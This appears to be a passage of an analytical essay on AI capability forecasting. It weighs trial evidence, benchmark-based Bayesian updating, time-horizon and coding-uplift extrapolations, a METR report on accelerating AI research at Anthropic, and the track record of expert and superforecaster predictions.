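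Only the laboratory trial provides evidence about physical skill, and its support for that explanation is mixed. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch someone's hands. But the model group's clearest advantage was in cell culture, which depends heavily on technique. On another task, the models' written answers were often wrong, so poor manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. A trial that gave the same models to experienced technicians could separate the effects of wrong answers from those of poor manual skill, because the technicians would already have the skill.

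### Old models in slow studies

A trial takes months to run and often longer to publish, and models improve in the meantime.

| Study | Models | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Tool almost identical to one based on GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Hong and colleagues | o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 near the end | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
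| He and colleagues | Several, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2024 to April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | July 2026 |

The two studies with the most disappointing results for patients and the public relied largely or entirely on chat models that predate reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how a reasoning model from late 2026 would perform in the same clinic. The laboratory trial included reasoning models, but those are now more than a year old.

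The best check would be to repeat the same study with newer models. METR came closest to this with the ten developers who took part in both of its trials. The full group was slower with AI in the first trial, and those who returned for the second were apparently faster with it. The intervals overlap slightly, and the tasks and tools also changed, but newer models are a likely reason for much of the difference. Newer models can't be the full explanation, since Kirgis and colleagues tested models only months old and the agents still couldn't produce a publishable paper.

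## What the results imply for capability forecasts

Trials can only test existing models, so anyone planning for later ones needs a forecast. Many forecasts start from benchmark scores. A forecaster can treat a score above the experts' as a milestone toward general AI, extend the trend in scores, or model how higher scores relate to performance on real work.

### Beating experts as a milestone

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive within ten years. She gives a new model a 90% chance of outscoring experts on an upcoming test if transformative AI will arrive in that time, and a 60% chance if it won't, since developers train models on this kind of question in either case. These numbers are illustrative.

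If the model passes the experts, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for near:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%

How far the forecast moves depends on how much the two chances differ.

| Chance of passing if near | Chance of passing if far | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |

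The test in the last row is the least diagnostic, because a model would probably pass it in either case. A pass therefore moves the forecast by only 3 points. In the middle row, the forecaster already expected a pass, so a pass moves the forecast by 9 points, while a failure would move it by 20.

Further tests add to the evidence only if they measure something different. If five tests like the one in the middle row were independent (given that AI is near, or that it is far), passing all five would raise the forecast from 30% to 76%. If any model that passes one of them also passes the other four, passing all five would raise the forecast only to 39%, the same as passing one. Exams in physics, chemistry and medicine are probably between these two cases, since they differ in subject but share a format.

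The weak point of this method is the estimated chance that a model would pass the benchmark even if transformative AI were far off. Nobody can measure that chance, and forecasters can easily set it too low. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a feat many people had considered a sign of real intelligence, but no transformation followed. Forecasters can also justify almost any revision if they wait until they see the result to choose the chances of passing with transformative AI near and far, so it helps to write both down first.

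### Extending the trend in scores

A single benchmark can't show a trend for long, because models' scores eventually approach its maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like the psychometric methods used for exams, it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

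In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put the current level of the index at 161 and its growth at about 15 points a year. At that rate, the index would reach 191 by August 2028. But no score on the index corresponds to being as good as a professional, so we can't infer from this projection what a model scoring 191 could do.

The straight line also depends on how quickly developers increase training compute and improve their algorithms. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and that better algorithms add more at a steady rate. If companies can no longer afford to keep multiplying their compute, growth in the index should slow unless algorithms improve faster.

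The mix of tests in an index also matters. Anthropic's version of the index has diverged from Epoch AI's, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks where the model acts over many steps), while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. Todd prefers Anthropic's version for judging whether AI will speed up AI research. That seems reasonable, but a company's own index is harder for outsiders to check.

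Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Reasoning training may have permanently sped up progress, or the boost may fade once developers have used up the easy gains.

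### Extending time horizons

Time horizons avoid one of the index's problems because they are measured in human working time. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR's revised data imply a factor of about 10 a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The difference greatly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows when each trend would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month.

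| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2029 | Spring 2028 | Late 2026 |
| 3.6 months | Summer 2027 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2026 |

Reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week fit the faster trend fairly well. Starting from 12 hours in February, the faster trend reaches about 46 hours by September, compared with 24 hours on the slower trend.

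*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been raising the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing once it is large. Todd reports the opposite argument, that growth should eventually become faster than exponential. A model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks has most of what it needs to do so over several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

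This disagreement has large consequences. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes unlimited in the same period. The first few doublings look nearly the same either way, and METR's recent measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two cases.

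Forecasters also have to choose the horizon at which AI could take over a job. The AI Futures Project considers this a huge weakness of the method. The project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It isn't sure what horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

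### Measuring the speed-up directly

For this reason, the AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, an estimate of how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The estimate is meant to measure the gap between test scores and useful work rather than assume there is none. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

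Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the uplift in August 2026 at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value, which is hard to know.

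| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from METR's second trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

Much of the evidence for the doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Uplift reported at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this estimate to about 3.5 months because one model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further. The AI Futures Project concedes that staff probably overestimate their gains but argues that this bias would have to be growing quickly to create the trend.

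That reply is weaker than it looks because the two surveys differed. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Also, when uplift is small, a small error in it causes a large proportional change in uplift minus 1. If the true starting uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the same data would give a doubling time of 2.7 months instead of 2. Developers in METR's first trial felt faster while AI slowed them down, which is another reason to be cautious about the survey figures.

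A third method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity a company can sell.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. This agreement is only modest support, since the same few people guessed the parameters for all three. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays caused by laws, pauses or accidents.

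### The report that changed forecasts in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) affected these forecasts more than any benchmark result. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to unreleased models' scores. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the underlying measurement, that Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

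METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI is helping to build better AI, progress could keep accelerating, but forecasters who extend a trend line assume that it won't.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier growth it used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

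Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says one could argue from the released models alone that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress did not lastingly change. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

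The AI Futures Project responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give a similar result (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6. The project's most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of reaching at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

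They then forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
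| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations in the full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the methods rely on about a year of observations, largely from one company, so their data differ less than the table suggests. The earliest date also comes from filtering the simulations, which is odd because it assumes the model is right. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, progress may be unusually fast by the model's standards, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues explore what was wrong with their model, but they call that analysis preliminary and draw no strong conclusions.

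How quickly research speeds up from here depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

A hypothetical example shows why compounding matters. At twice the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so ten years' worth takes five years without compounding. If each year's worth of progress raises the speed by another 20%, ten years' worth takes about two and a half years. If each one doubles the speed again, ten years' worth takes just under 12 months.

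METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. A bottleneck could also lie outside those three, such as in judging results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments without help but couldn't tell which results were worth having.

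### How earlier forecasts turned out

Professional AI forecasters have often underestimated progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the progress that occurred on four AI measures had been given an average probability of 9.7% by the superforecasters and 24.6% by the experts. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

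The four mistakes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. The same group overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture, so it wasn't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has made similar errors. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey that included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

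The experts' forecast was too low, but the evidence that it was off by five years is weaker than the percentages suggest. The benchmark's problems change over time, and scores on later sets may be lower. This subset had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% corresponds to two. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by any model by only two.

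Forecasters who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through the social media posts and newsletter of the website AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
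|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, two others were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found enough of them that even a perfect solver might have scored only about 84%. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' ability correctly but failed to account for the benchmark's flaws.

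The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This is some evidence against the common view that models improve quickly on tests but become useful slowly, although high revenue doesn't show how much customers gained.

Epoch AI had also expected models to clearly pass its human baseline of 30 to 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The 40.7% in the table is in the middle of that range. The forecast was wrong about the timing, and models have improved for another year since then. The baseline was also so uncertain that hardly any score below 50% could have shown that models had clearly passed it.

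Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, pooled the AI questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no overall bias in either direction. Accuracy in predicting benchmark results also doesn't show whose views on general AI to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 study, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

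### Forecasts of general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's longer-range forecasts from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

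The experts' dates for AGI are conditional, which is easy to overlook. Their median estimates are an 80% chance that the condition is met and, if it is, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Taken at face value, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also give a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 if the condition is met, which makes the overall chance by then about 20%.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect something much sooner. In July 2026, the site's question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and success on written tests is weak evidence that a system could meet that requirement. The question's date has moved later even while benchmark scores were rising, which would be consistent with forecasters deciding that scores are a poor guide to the remaining requirements.

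| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 40% by 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard than the panel, requiring AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, yet they expect it much earlier. Definitions therefore can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. Part of the gap arises because their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel had to allow for one, as well as for the cost limit and the need to persuade most panellists. The panel also answered six months before METR's report.

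Lifland and colleagues have also revised their forecasts quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that Lifland then moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A three-year shift after one report may well be justified by the evidence, but the forecast could move back just as far.

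80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable. The wording of questions may also influence the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slowest of three scenarios for 2030 in an earlier question to the expert panel included something close to AGI.

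### How far to revise a forecast

Someone who agreed with the expert panel in May 2026 has to decide how far to move their forecast from 2050. The panel's own record is part of the case for a large change. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The best 80% horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts were therefore predicting a marked slowdown, and there was little sign of one. They had expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

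The breadth of the results is also evidence of a large change. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas general-purpose reasoning models have outscored specialists in virology, diagnosis and programming contests, which a separate trick for each test wouldn't explain. But most of these tests have the same form, a complete question with a checkable answer, and models have done much worse when they had to find the facts or judge whether a result mattered. Success across many subjects is therefore weaker evidence that a model could do a whole job than success across many kinds of work would be.

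Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress have reason to revise their forecasts once, but not again for the same mistake. Someone who already expects fast progress learns little when it arrives. Mowshowitz criticizes the reaction to METR's report on these grounds, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He agrees with moving forecasts earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

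One argument for changing forecasts only slightly concerns how people choose test questions. In early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests, yet did only about as well as Hungary's best eighth-grader on a national school competition. One competition problem asked whether a grasshopper could visit every positive whole number exactly once while using each whole-number jump length exactly once. Five students aged about 14 or 15 solved it, and o3-mini never did. The post's explanation is that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answers a computer can easily check, such as whole numbers, and that these problems tend to need less creativity than proofs.

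The warning was right about o3-mini, but the gap closed quickly. By July 2025, models were writing proofs at gold-medal level, and in 2026 they proved results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. A weakness on tasks that are hard to grade may therefore last months rather than decades, at least where there is a slower or more expensive way to check the work. It could last much longer in fields where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

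Training aimed at tests is a related reason for caution. Companies advertise their scores on well-known benchmarks, and some employ people to raise them. In the worked example, this makes a model more likely to outscore experts even if transformative AI is far off, so each new success should change the forecast less. This is less of a problem for evidence from revenue and the speed of AI research, which developers can't raise by training models for tests. It still applies to METR's estimate, which is based on an index of benchmark scores.

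Yann LeCun's objection after the Riemann proof concerns everyday skills. According to NDTV, he said that teenagers learn to drive quickly, while fully self-driving cars still don't exist despite billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Critics answered that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving taxis already carry paying customers.

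Physical skill matters little for forecasts of AI research or office work, since neither requires a robot. LeCun's comparison is more relevant as a claim about learning. If models need far more practice than people to learn a skill, they may struggle in jobs that generate little data, even if they do well where data or automatic checks are plentiful. AI research has unusually large amounts of both, so it could speed up greatly while many other professions change slowly. A forecaster who accepts this would bring forward her date for automated AI research by more than her date for general AI, unless she expects automated researchers to find a way for models to learn from less data.

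The shortest forecasts can be tested soon. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and all of them predict one by mid-2028. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. If AI companies still need their human researchers then, these forecasters will have to move their predictions to later dates.
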